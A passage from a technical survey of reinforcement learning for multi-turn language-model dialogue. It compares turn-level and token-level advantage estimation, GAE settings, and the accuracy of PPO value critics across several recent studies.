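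The experiments also don't show whether the extra continuations were worth generating, because no run used the two-part critic without branches. Settling this would require a comparison with the same number of ordinary conversations. The run with a single shared value did worse than imitation alone, which suggests that the form of the critic matters a great deal, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of branching.

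### When the simulated user is unlike a real one

All of these dialogue methods measure a reply's effect on simulated users. In the clarifying question example, 30% of users volunteer the missing detail after a poor answer. Suppose that the simulator is more helpful than real people and does so 70% of the time. The estimated value of answering at once is then

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62,$$

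the same as for asking. The estimated difference is zero instead of 0.24, and training has no reason to prefer the question. More continuations cannot reveal the error, because every one of them uses the same simulator. Ordinary conversations with that simulator have the same bias, but the methods in this section depend on it more heavily, since a real user cannot go back and answer a different reply.

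Of the dialogue studies here, only the CollabLLM study tested its trained model in live conversations with people. Wu and colleagues asked 201 crowd workers to write documents with the help of an anonymous assistant. Those who worked with CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who worked with the comparison models. So training with a simulated user can produce replies that help real users, at least in a writing task. In the study by Ma and colleagues, human judges only read conversations with simulated users. They preferred the trained policy to the GPT-5.5 systems in 13 of 27 comparisons and the GPT-5.5 systems in three, with no clear difference in the rest.

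## Bootstrapping, and values by turn or by token

In the clarifying question example, it takes about 33 pairs of conversations to establish that asking is better than answering at once. Much of the noise comes from the second turn, where even an informed assistant fails one time in five. If a critic accurately predicted the expected reward from the informed and uninformed states, training could stop each conversation as soon as the user had responded and use that prediction in place of the reward.

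The parameter $\lambda$ in GAE controls how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic's predictions rather than sampled rewards. The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on whether a step is a whole reply or a single token, and researchers disagree about which is better.

### From temporal-difference errors to GAE

The temporal-difference error $\delta_m$ uses one observed reward and then relies on the critic. Adding the next error, suitably discounted, postpones this reliance by one turn:

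$$\delta_m + \gamma\,\delta_{m+1} = r_m + \gamma\, r_{m+1} + \gamma^2 V_\phi(s_{m+2}) - V_\phi(s_m).$$

The prediction for $s_{m+1}$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. In general, the sum of $n$ errors contains $n$ observed rewards followed by a prediction. As $n$ increases, the sum includes more noise from later turns but depends less on the critic.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, avoided choosing a single $n$ by averaging all these estimates. The estimate with $n$ errors has weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}$, and the one that reaches the end of the conversation takes whatever weight is left. The error $\delta_{m+k}$ occurs in every estimate with $n > k$, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^k$. The average is therefore

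$$\hat A_m = \sum_{k=0}^{M-m} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{m+k}.$$

Programs compute it backwards from the last turn, using $\hat A_m = \delta_m + \gamma\lambda \hat A_{m+1}$.

At $\lambda = 0$ only $\delta_m$ remains, and ArCHer's critic over whole replies works at this end of the range. At $\lambda = 1$ all the later predictions cancel, which leaves $G_m - V_\phi(s_m)$. With a single terminal reward and no discount, the values in between have a simple form:

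$$\hat A_m = \lambda^{M-m} R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{M-m} \lambda^{k-1} V_\phi(s_{m+k}) - V_\phi(s_m).$$

The actual reward has weight $\lambda^{M-m}$, and the critic's later predictions share the rest. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the reward has 63% of the weight for the first reply in a ten-turn conversation.

### Three critics and one opening reply

Take one conversation that opens with a question and another that opens with an immediate answer, and subtract the second opening's estimated advantage from the first's. With exact state values and $\lambda = 0$, each conversation contributes 0.8 or 0.2, depending on which state it reaches. The variance of the difference is

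$$2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 \times (0.8 - 0.2)^2 = 0.151,$$

compared with 0.471 for the terminal rewards. The same precision as before, a standard error of 0.12, now takes $0.151/0.12^2 \approx 11$ pairs instead of 33. Each conversation also needs only one reply, so the assistant writes 22 replies instead of 132.

Suppose the critic instead predicts 0.6 for the informed state and 0.4 for the uninformed one. The estimated difference between the openings falls from 0.24 to 0.08, but the noise also shrinks by a factor of three, so 11 pairs are still enough to see which opening is better. However, training puts too little weight on the opening relative to the second reply, because an observed reward follows the second reply directly and credit for that reply does not shrink. Researchers have observed this flattening of predictions in real critics.

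A critic that predicts 0.4 for the informed state and 0.6 for the uninformed one is much worse. The estimated difference is −0.08, so training favours answering at once. After 11 pairs the standard error is 0.04, and after 1,100 it is 0.004, but the estimate stays at −0.08.

The table shows how a larger $\lambda$ changes these results. Each entry gives the average estimated difference and, in brackets, the number of pairs needed to reduce the standard error to half that difference.

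| $\lambda$ | Exact critic (0.8, 0.2) | Flattened critic (0.6, 0.4) | Swapped critic (0.4, 0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.24 (11) | 0.08 (11) | −0.08 (wrong sign) |
| 0.5 | 0.24 (16) | 0.16 (23) | 0.08 (61) |
| 0.95 | 0.24 (31) | 0.23 (32) | 0.22 (34) |
| 1 | 0.24 (33) | 0.24 (33) | 0.24 (33) |

In a two-turn conversation, a setting of 0.95 is nearly Monte Carlo, so even the swapped critic does little harm, but the exact critic saves only two pairs out of 33. Over 20 turns, the reward's weight in the first reply's advantage falls to 38%, so the critic's accuracy matters much more.

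### Turns or tokens as steps

Most language-model implementations of PPO treat each token as a step, a convention from single-reply training, so the critic makes a prediction before every token. If the step is a whole reply, the critic makes one prediction per turn.

The same $\lambda$ has very different effects when each step is a turn and when each step is a token. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and no discount, an error five turns ahead has a weight of $0.95^5 = 0.77$ if steps are turns. If steps are tokens, an error 200 tokens ahead, perhaps two turns, has a weight of about 0.00004. A token's credit then depends almost entirely on how the critic's predictions change over the next few dozen tokens, usually before the user has responded. If the clarifying question is 100 tokens long, the user's response has a weight of only 0.006 in the credit for the question's first token.

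In the experiment by Ahmadian and colleagues, reward kept rising as $\lambda$ increased to 1, but they trained on single replies, so their $\lambda$ applied to tokens. In a reply of 60 tokens, a $\lambda$ of 0.95 gives the actual reward about 5% of the weight at the first token. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a $\lambda$ of 0.95 per turn.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Turn-PPO* that token-level PPO must keep both $\lambda$ and the discount at 1, because even a tiny reduction leaves early tokens with almost no signal from the reward. With turns as steps, they could tune both, and found a discount of 0.99 and a $\lambda$ of 0.9 relatively stable and best in their tests. But a token-level $\lambda$ can be converted to a turn-level one, and the result depends on the length of the reply. A token-level $\lambda$ of 0.9995 is equivalent to a turn-level $\lambda$ of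 about 0.95 for a 100-token reply and roughly 0.8 for a 400-token reply. With the same token-level $\lambda$, longer replies would therefore weaken the link between earlier replies and the outcome.

Li and colleagues also argue that turns are easier for the critic than tokens. Within a reply, each state is the previous state plus one token, but between replies a block of outside text arrives. They expect a critic that must handle both kinds of step to drift towards an average of the two. This is plausible, but their evidence is the policy's reward, and they don't report the critic's error.

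Their method, Turn-PPO, works as follows:

1. The critic reads the history up to the last token of the newest incoming message and predicts one value, before the policy replies.
2. Its training target is the discounted return that the sampled trajectory earned from that turn onwards.
3. GAE runs over turns, and every token in a reply gets the reply's advantage.
4. PPO's clipping applies to the probability ratio of the whole reply.

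The computing cost is the same as for token-level PPO, because the models process the same text.

### Experiments that compare the two units

Li and colleagues tested Turn-PPO on WebShop, where the model must find and buy a product on a simulated shopping site, and on a text version of Sokoban. Three other studies compared turns with tokens in training agents. *ERA* (2025) trained vision-language models to carry out physical tasks in simulation. *Hybrid Advantage Estimation with Unified Critic for VLM Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used five visual environments, including Sokoban, navigation and robot manipulation. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used WebShop, a visual Sokoban and two text worlds (ALFWorld for household tasks and ScienceWorld for scientific ones).

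| Study | Task and measure | Tokens as steps | Turns as steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | WebShop, 3B model, average reward | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Li and colleagues | Sokoban, 7B model, average reward | 2.90 | 3.74 |
| *ERA* | Household tasks, success | 58.8% | 65.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | ScienceWorld, success | 40.6% | 50.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Sokoban, sparse reward, success | 35.4% | 78.1% |
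| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Sokoban, success | 59% | 38% |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Average over five environments, success | 81% | 47% |

Turn-level values do better in most rows, but the two visual Sokoban results contradict each other, even though both studies trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Chance or differences in implementation could explain the contradiction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that token-level PPO's success rate on Sokoban had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across runs. Chen and colleagues report much smaller spreads, but they evaluated one trained model three times, so their spreads leave out differences between training runs.

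The large gap in the last row comes mostly from three of the four robot skills, on which turn-level PPO scored zero and token-level PPO scored 99% or 100%. Leaving out those three skills reduces the gap from 34 points to about 5. A score of exactly zero looks more like a failure to start learning than like slightly worse credit assignment.

Turn-PPO also changes two things at once, because its clipping applies to whole replies. Li and colleagues found that it clipped far more often than token-level PPO, and they attribute some of its stability to this. Their experiments do show that both forms of PPO can be more stable than GRPO, which collapsed in three of their five settings while neither form of PPO did. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation, or its penalty for moving away from the starting model, did not prevent the collapse.

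In all these tasks, the model interacts with a program. A shopping site or a game board usually responds to an action in the same way each time, but a user may not, so the scores are weak evidence about conversations.

### What the bias bounds compare

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical comparison. Let $e$ be the critic's largest error and let every turn have $I$ tokens. They bound the bias of the two advantage estimates by

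$$\left(1 + \frac{\gamma^I(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma^I\lambda}\right)e \;\;\text{by turn}, \qquad \left(1 + \frac{\gamma(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma\lambda}\right)e \;\;\text{by token},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount per token. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 100 tokens a turn and $\lambda = 0.95$, the factors are about 1.03 by turn and 1.83 by token. This seems to favour turns strongly.

The 1 in each factor comes from the error in $V_\phi(s_m)$, the prediction that the estimate subtracts as a baseline, so it cannot bias the policy gradient. The second terms, 0.03 and 0.83, come from bootstrapping, and they differ because of the discount. Over 100 tokens, a discount of 0.99 per token becomes 0.37 per turn, so errors about later turns have little effect. The rewards in those turns also have little effect, and a terminal reward nine turns away has a weight of about 0.0001. The turn-level estimate therefore has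 little bias, but it estimates a return that barely depends on how the conversation ends.

With no discount, both factors are 2, so the bound is the same for turns and tokens. It is also looser than necessary because it allows for endless conversations. In a conversation of $M$ steps, the formula for a terminal reward gives a factor of $2 - \lambda^{M-m}$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the factor for the first of ten turns is 1.37 by turn and 2.00 by token, so applying $\lambda$ by turn does limit the damage from a bad critic. Most of this benefit again comes from the scale of $\lambda$, since a token-level $\lambda$ of 0.9995 gives 1.39.

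By contrast, the variance bound is larger by turn than by token. With the discounted settings above, the factor is about 9,400 by turn and 280 by token. The turn-level bound allows for all the token errors in a reply being correlated. With an exact critic, successive errors are uncorrelated and their variances add, so the real difference could be far smaller.

### Credit within a reply

A turn-level advantage applies equally to every token in a reply. If the advantage is positive and the reply contains a useful question and a pointless apology, both become more likely. Token-level values could in principle distinguish the question from the apology, which is the reason for combining them with turn-level advantages.

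The hybrid estimator of Zhang, Wang and colleagues, HyGAE, takes a weighted average:

$$\hat A_{m,i} = \alpha\,\hat A_m^{\text{turn}} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat A_{m,i}^{\text{token}},$$

where $i$ numbers the tokens in reply $m$ and $\alpha$ is normally 0.5. One critic supplies both kinds of value and trains on a similar mixture of returns. With exact advantages, every $\alpha$ gives the same average gradient, provided that the turn discount equals the token discount compounded over the reply. Any benefit must therefore come from lower noise or from a smaller effect of the critic's errors.

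HyGAE succeeded in 91% of cases on average, ten points more than token-level PPO. About four-fifths of that lead came from Sokoban and one of the two street-navigation tests. The success rates for different values of $\alpha$ were:

| Weight on the turn-level advantage | Sokoban | FrozenLake (path finding) | Robot skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (tokens only) | 59% | 72% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 76% | 73% |
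| 0.5 | 83% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 78% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 (turns only) | 38% | 70% | 25% |

An equal mixture did best on all three tasks. But the robot-skill scores fall, rise and fall again as $\alpha$ increases, which is hard to explain except by variation between runs. The critic's training target also mattered. On Sokoban, training collapsed when every token was given the same turn-level return as its target.

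Chen and colleagues see a flaw in adding the two advantages directly. Both contain an overall judgement of the reply, so the token-level part changes the reply's total credit as well as its distribution. Their method, VETTA, first subtracts the average token-level advantage $\bar A_m^{\text{token}}$ within the reply:

$$\hat A_{m,i} = \hat A_m^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\left(\hat A_{m,i}^{\text{token}} - \bar A_m^{\text{token}}\right).$$

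The critic has separate outputs for turn values and token values. Both $\lambda$ and the discount are 0.95 for turns and 1 for tokens. Chen and colleagues compared several versions on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Credit for the policy | Values the critic learns | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token | Token | 44.8% |
| Token | Both | 67.4% |
| Turn | Turn | 68.0% |
| Turn | Both | 59.8% |
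| Turn plus token, added directly | Both | 55.0% |
| Turn plus centred token | Both | 72.8% |

Centring raised success by 17.8 points over direct addition. However, $\alpha$ was 3 in both runs, so direct addition made the overall credit for each reply, and its noise, roughly four times as large. A smaller $\alpha$ might have removed much of the difference. Teaching the critic a second kind of value raised success by 22.6 points with token credit but lowered it by 8.2 with turn credit, though in each case the rule for the policy's credit stayed the same. Either the critic's training matters as much as the way of combining advantages, or single runs vary too much for a 4.8-point lead over turn credit alone to mean much.

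The best $\alpha$ also differed between tasks. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 3 increased the success rate on WebShop from 59.7% to 73.8% but reduced it on ALFWorld from 91.9% to 79.8%. GiGPO, a critic-free method that compares actions taken in the same state, reached 67.4% on WebShop, so VETTA would have finished behind it there with $\alpha = 1$.

Chen and colleagues show that, with VETTA's token settings and a reward only at the end of the task, the sampled return cancels out of the centred part. This leaves the critic's average prediction over the reply minus its prediction just before the token, so a token gets extra credit if the predictions rise after it. If the critic is exact and the reply's length is fixed, this multiplies each token's correct credit by a factor that falls from about $1+\alpha$ at the start of the reply to 1 at the end. If the critic is wrong, more samples do not correct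 the error in the centred part, as with bootstrapping at $\lambda = 0$.

VETTA weakens the objection that critics need a lot of computation. Keeping only the first two of the model's 28 layers in the critic cut the critic's computing time by 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop. Policies trained with the small critic also succeeded more often than those trained with the full one.

### Turn and token advantages in social dialogue

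The method closest to conversation is OMAR. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, train a single model to play every participant in a dialogue, and each participant gets a reward at the end. They worry that token-level PPO makes the advantages noisy because it treats the conversation as one very long sequence. OMAR therefore first uses GAE over turns to convert the final reward into an advantage for each turn. It then treats that advantage as a reward at the end of the reply and uses GAE over the reply's tokens to spread it among them. *VAGEN* (2025) describes an earlier two-level estimator for vision-language agents. In ERA's comparison on household tasks, that kind of estimator reached 60.4%, compared with 58.8% for a token-level estimator and 65.2% for a turn-level one.

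OMAR takes the value of a turn from its last token, when the reply is written or nearly so, whereas Turn-PPO takes it before the reply begins. In the clarifying question example, an exact critic predicts 0.5 before the opening reply and 0.62 once the assistant has asked its question. Subtracting 0.62 from the reward leaves an average of zero, so OMAR's first stage gives the question no credit. The token stage can restore the missing 0.12, because the critic's predictions rise by that amount during the reply. But if it also subtracts the last token's value from the made-up reward, as a standard GAE calculation would, asking and answering get equal credit. The description of OMAR does not specify which calculation it uses.

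Jiang, Shi and colleagues used OMAR to train Qwen2.5-7B on SOTOPIA role-plays with up to five turns per participant. In 100 conversations with the untrained model, the OMAR-trained model scored higher on the reported social criteria than both the untrained model and one trained with Sotopia-RL. GPT-5 models generated both the training rewards and the evaluation scores. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Werewolf, a group discussion game with hidden roles, and the werewolf side's win rate rose from about 55% to 72%.

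These results don't show that the two-stage estimator helped, because the experiments include no run with ordinary token-level or turn-level PPO. Training also failed easily without a preliminary round of imitation, early stopping and a quality filter. A poor reply could still earn a high advantage if its side won, so GPT-5 checked the quality of each reply, and those that failed received no positive credit. SocialRL, which uses turns as steps, doesn't compare them with token-level steps in conversation either.

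## How accurately language-model critics predict returns

With a $\lambda$ of 0.95 per turn, a critic's predictions carry 37% of the weight in the advantage of the first reply in a ten-turn conversation. Whether the predictions help or harm training depends on their accuracy, which researchers can measure directly by sampling repeated continuations from the same state.

### Checking predictions against continuations

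A single outcome can't show whether a prediction was good, because a critic that predicts 0.8 may be exactly right even if the conversation fails. The standard test is therefore to take states from the policy's own outputs, sample $K$ continuations from each, and use their average reward as the reference value $\hat V(s)$.

The reference has errors too. If the reward is 1 or 0 and the true value is 0.5, its standard error is 0.11 with 20 continuations and 0.03 with 256. These errors add to the measured error of the critic:

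$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V_\phi(s) - \hat V(s))^2 \mid s\big] = \big(V_\phi(s) - V^\pi(s)\big)^2 + \frac{V^\pi(s)\,(1 - V^\pi(s))}{K}.$$

An exact critic would therefore still appear slightly wrong. The continuations must also come from the policy whose values the critic is meant to predict. *TPPO* (2026) notes that PPO's critic normally learns the values of the policy that generated the latest batch, so the correct values change whenever the policy does.

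### Explained variance and ranking

Explained variance is cheaper to compute because it uses only the returns that training has already collected:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(G - V_\phi(s)\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)}.$$

At the second turn of the clarifying question example, the returns have a variance of 0.25. Even an exact critic leaves a variance of 0.16, so the explained variance can be at most 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36.

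| Prediction in the informed state | Prediction in the uninformed state | Explained variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 (exact) | 0.2 (exact) | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.28 |

At the first turn, even an exact critic has an explained variance of zero, because all conversations start from the same state. A low value can therefore mean either that the critic is poor or that the outcome is still uncertain. Explained variance is also unaffected by any error that is the same in every state. For example, if the true expected returns in two states are 0.8 and 0.2, a critic that predicts 0.6 and 0.0 gets the same score as an exact one.

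A critic can have a high explained variance and still be unable to tell a good reply from a bad one. Suppose half of all requests are easy, with a 95% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. A good reply raises the chance by two percentage points and a bad one lowers it by two. A critic that predicts success only from whether the request is easy or hard has an explained variance of $0.45^2/0.25 = 0.81$, but it gives good and bad replies to the same request the same score.

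How much the critic's accuracy matters depends on $\lambda$. When $\lambda < 1$, training bootstraps from the critic's predictions, so the critic has to rank the states that different replies lead to. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic only supplies a baseline, and a baseline that reflects just the difficulty of the request already removes much of the noise.

### A critic with high explained variance and poor rankings

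Kazemnejad and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the PPO critic that VinePPO replaces with average returns of sampled continuations. The critic's explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9 across their tasks, which they took as a sign that it was well trained. They then compared its predictions with the average return of 256 continuations from each step of DeepSeekMath 7B's solutions to competition problems.

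The VinePPO paper counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the reference value. The critic's accuracy started low and gradually rose to 65%, while VinePPO's estimates were correct 70% to 90% of the time. The critic sometimes made large errors, predicting high returns for states from which the policy almost never succeeded.

VinePPO normally averages nine continuations, each scored 0 or 1, so its estimate cannot come within 0.05 of the true value when that value is 0.5. Its accuracy of 70% to 90% at that tolerance therefore implies that most states had values close to 0 or 1. The critic missed by more than 0.05 in over a third of cases, even though most solutions were already nearly certain to succeed or fail.

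In the ranking test, the policy wrote five possible next steps from the same state, and the critic had to give its highest prediction to the step with the highest reference value. The critic's accuracy stayed near chance (20%) for most of training and improved only slightly, while VinePPO's estimate was usually highest for the correct step.

These rankings could not have biased the PPO runs in the same study, because Kazemnejad and colleagues had tuned $\lambda$ and settled on 1, so their critic served only as a baseline. VinePPO gained from more than a better baseline, since it also replaced the noisy final reward with an average. The ranking result is therefore stronger evidence against bootstrapping from such a critic than against using it as a baseline.

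### The State Value Estimation Benchmark

A critic that predicts returns only from each problem's difficulty would produce both results, and a later benchmark found something close to this. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected partial solutions to problems in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. They kept only problems that the policy solved between 10% and 80% of the time and used 20 continuations from each state as the reference.

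To isolate the critic, the researchers froze the policy and trained the critic on stored solutions. The main test used Qwen2.5-1.5B for both the policy and the critic, with about 1,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 states. On unseen problems, the critic had a mean absolute error of 0.161, compared with 0.164 for the average reward of 40 solutions to the same problem, the kind of baseline GRPO uses. After training on the test problems themselves, the critic had an error of 0.152. Its predictions clustered tightly around the 40-solution average, regardless of where in the solution the state came from.

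Chen, Dong and colleagues describe this as a collapse to the group average. Matching that average on an unseen problem is still impressive, because computing the average takes 40 solutions and the critic needs none. For dialogue training with only four conversations per scenario, a critic this good would be a better baseline than the group mean, but it would be nearly useless for assigning credit within a conversation.

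The same study proposed two estimators that need neither a critic nor extra continuations. Numca, for mathematics, treats the numbers that have appeared so far in a solution as milestones. It estimates a state's value as the average final reward of all sampled solutions to that problem that reached the same set of numbers. Hista uses the language model's internal representations to find the most similar states among the sampled solutions to the same problem, then averages their final rewards, giving closer states more weight.

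The table shows mean absolute errors with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the policy. The critic had trained on the test problems.

| Estimator | Maths with many numbers | General maths | Science | General questions | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group average of 40 solutions | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| PPO critic | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
| Numca | 0.132 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.154 |
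| Hista | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| One continuation | 0.223 | 0.235 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
| Two continuations | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |
| Three continuations | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.114 | 0.083 |

In every subject, the critic's error is 8% to 10% lower than the group average's, so the critic had learned a little about progress within a solution, or memorized some of it. Noise in the reference values makes this difference look smaller than it is. In the first column, the error of a single continuation implies that even an exact estimator would have shown an error of up to about 0.07.

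Hista predicted returns about as accurately as two continuations, measured by mean absolute error. This measure probably makes the continuations look better than they would be as a baseline. Their estimates are often exactly right but sometimes far off, and the noise that a baseline adds to the gradient depends on the squared error, which gives large errors more weight.

Both estimators can also bias the gradient when used as baselines, because the baseline can depend on the outcome it helps to score. If only one solution reached a particular set of numbers, Numca's estimate for that state is the solution's own reward, so the advantage is zero whatever the policy did. Hista's neighbours can include other states from the same solution, which share its reward.

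The gains in training were small. Adding Hista to DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, raised the average score on eight mathematics benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.6 points for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For Qwen3 models, the change ranged from −0.4 to +2.3 points. A small mathematics model averaged 55.5% with Numca, compared with 54.1% with GRPO.

### Value flattening

A critic that predicts roughly the same value throughout a solution misses the moments that decide the outcome. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this value flattening in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on competition mathematics and examined 64 solutions at 19 evenly spaced points, sampling 128 to 256 continuations from each point to estimate the chance of success. That chance often jumped between neighbouring points while the critic's prediction hardly moved. Sometimes the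 prediction moved in the wrong direction.

During training, the critic became better at distinguishing solutions that would succeed from ones that would fail, but its predictions varied less within each solution. Explained variance could therefore rise while the critic became worse at assigning credit.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related failure in two examples. The critic's prediction fell when a contradiction appeared in the solution, but not at the earlier mistake that had caused it. The paper attributes this to critics learning to predict final success rather than the correctness of each step. That cannot be the whole explanation, because an exact prediction of final success would also fall at the mistake, unless the policy usually recovered from such mistakes.

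### Proposed causes of flattening

Kazemnejad and colleagues suggested that critics memorise their training data, because the critic's error in their tests grew as solutions went on. They reasoned that early steps resemble the training data while later ones are more varied. But the error would also grow for a critic that memorised nothing and always predicted the problem's average success rate, because true values spread out as a solution proceeds.

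The benchmark of Chen, Dong and colleagues gives more direct evidence that memory helps the critic. Training on the test problems reduced its error from 0.161 to 0.152 in mathematics and from 0.220 to 0.198 in science. This comparison doesn't show that memory helps mainly with early steps.

Flattening may also get worse as the number of possible states grows. Li, Yan and colleagues tested this in FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a slippery grid without falling into holes. When they enlarged the grid and kept the training settings fixed, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate. A larger grid also makes success rarer and gives the critic less training on each square, so longer training might have corrected the predictions. The result is still relevant to conversations, where hardly any state occurs twice.

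The same researchers offer two explanations that concern the way critics train. With a terminal reward and $\lambda = 1$, every token in a solution has the same training target, $R$. If the critic's predictions at those tokens have mean $\bar v$ and variance $S^2$, its average loss over the solution is

$$L = (R - \bar v)^2 + S^2 .$$

The second term penalises any variation of the predictions within the solution.

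Over many samples, squared error is lowest when each prediction equals the average return from its state, so the equation is correct but does not imply that flat predictions minimise the loss. In the clarifying question example, exact predictions of 0.5 at the first turn and 0.8 or 0.2 at the second add a variance penalty of 0.0225 but reduce the other term from 0.25 to 0.1825, so the total falls from 0.25 to 0.205. The penalty can outweigh the reduction only if the critic fails to learn which states are better, for instance because each state appears only once in its training data.

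The remaining explanation is that neighbouring states are almost identical. Successive states in a solution differ by one token, so training on each pushes the critic's weights in nearly the same direction, and thousands of such updates may make the critic's predictions for them alike. Li, Yan and colleagues measured this similarity and found it was high throughout training and decreased with the distance between tokens.

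### Training the critic on fewer states

Their remedy, SP³O, follows from these two explanations. It trains the critic on only three states per solution, at 30%, 60% and 90% of its length, with one more at 95% for long solutions, and leaves the rest of PPO unchanged. This reduced the critic's squared error in tracking changes within a solution by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points.

| Model and tests (average accuracy, %) | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
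| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, seven mathematics benchmarks | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, seven mathematics benchmarks | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, six other reasoning benchmarks | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, six other reasoning benchmarks | 64.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

These runs used $\lambda = 1$, so the critic served only as a baseline. The smaller model's gain is surprisingly large for an improvement in the baseline alone. The larger model gained only 2 points over PPO in each set of tests. Ordinary PPO may have trained badly in the 4B run, where it also finished behind GRPO.

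A further experiment casts doubt on both explanations. When Li, Yan and colleagues chose the three states at random, accuracy was 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. Three random tokens in a long solution are usually far apart, and their variance penalty is no larger than that of three fixed ones. If the variance penalty or the similarity of neighbouring states were the main problem, random states should have helped too. Covering the end of the solution seems to matter, since removing the extra state at 95% raised the share of repetitive outputs from 1% to 18%. But accuracy without it was still 44.1%, so it remains unclear why the method works.

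### Whether one forward pass is enough

An ordinary critic reads the text and outputs a value estimate after a fixed number of layers. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that such a critic cannot compute some values. Theorists have constructed decision problems whose value functions are as hard to compute as any problem solvable in polynomial time. A transformer that answers in one pass can solve only a class of problems that most theorists believe is smaller. Letting the model write out intermediate steps lifts this limit, but adding parameters does not.

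The intuition applies to mathematics, where a critic may have to find the error in a solution to predict that it will fail. Finding it can take a person or a language model many steps of reasoning. But the theorem concerns the hardest cases of specially constructed problems. It doesn't show that the values of ordinary partial solutions, let alone conversations, are as hard to compute, or that they can't be closely approximated. Shan and colleagues also acknowledge that the proof allows far longer reasoning than is practical.

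They tested the prediction about size by training critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the values of one fixed policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, with ten random seeds for each size. The error was about the same for all sizes, as predicted, but it varied sharply between seeds. A limit on what a network can compute is the same for every seed, so the variation suggests that the training procedure is at least part of the problem.

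### Critics that reason before scoring

Shan and colleagues propose a generative critic instead. It writes a short analysis of the partial solution and ends with an integer from 0 to 10, which is divided by 10 to give the prediction $v$. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate. The critic first learns to imitate analyses by GPT-5, then trains by reinforcement learning with the reward $1 - (R - v)^2$, where $R$ is the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when $v$ equals the true value.

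The generative critics had lower errors than ordinary critics at every model size, improved as they got larger, and varied less between seeds. On held-out problems from the training dataset, the mean squared error fell from 0.067 to 0.053. The error fell more on problems from other sources, for example from 0.058 to 0.030 on science questions.

An error of 0.053 is still high. It corresponds to a typical miss of 0.23, about the same as from averaging five continuations in a state where the chance of success is 50%. Removing the information about the policy raised the generative critic's error from 0.051 to 0.058, a rise of about half the gap between the two kinds of critic, so reasoning does not account for the whole improvement.

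Shan and colleagues also repeated the ranking test with different numbers of candidate continuations of a solution:

| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The ordinary critic was clearly better than chance here, while the one in the VinePPO study was not for most of its training. This critic had trained on a frozen policy until its error stopped falling, whereas a critic in PPO has to follow a changing policy. The generative critic did better throughout, but it still picked the wrong candidate in almost three out of ten pairs. Some of these mistakes are harmless because the candidates are often about equally good.

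When the generative critic was trained alongside the policy, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9%, compared with 50.4% for PPO with a pre-trained ordinary critic and 50.2% for GRPO. Repeated runs confirmed the generative critic's lead, but the 1.5-point gain over PPO is modest, given that the critic was much better and each iteration required about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO.

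Prompting a strong model may not be enough to predict accurately how conversations will end. GPT-5 had the same information about the policy as the trained generative critic but no training on the policy's outcomes, and its error was 0.129, more than twice the critic's. A model that judges finished solutions well may still be poor at predicting how often a particular weaker model would complete an unfinished one.

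### Using the critic only when it helps

Instead of improving the critic, a training procedure can check whether its predictions are good enough to use. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, base this check on the sign of explained variance. If the critic predicts $V^\pi(s) + \epsilon(s)$ and its errors are unrelated to the randomness of the continuation, then

$$\text{EV} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(V^\pi(s)) - \operatorname{Var}(\epsilon(s))}{\operatorname{Var}(G)} .$$

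The numerator is the same comparison as in SocialRL's variance argument, but not weighted by the size of the gradient. A positive value favours the critic over a constant baseline.

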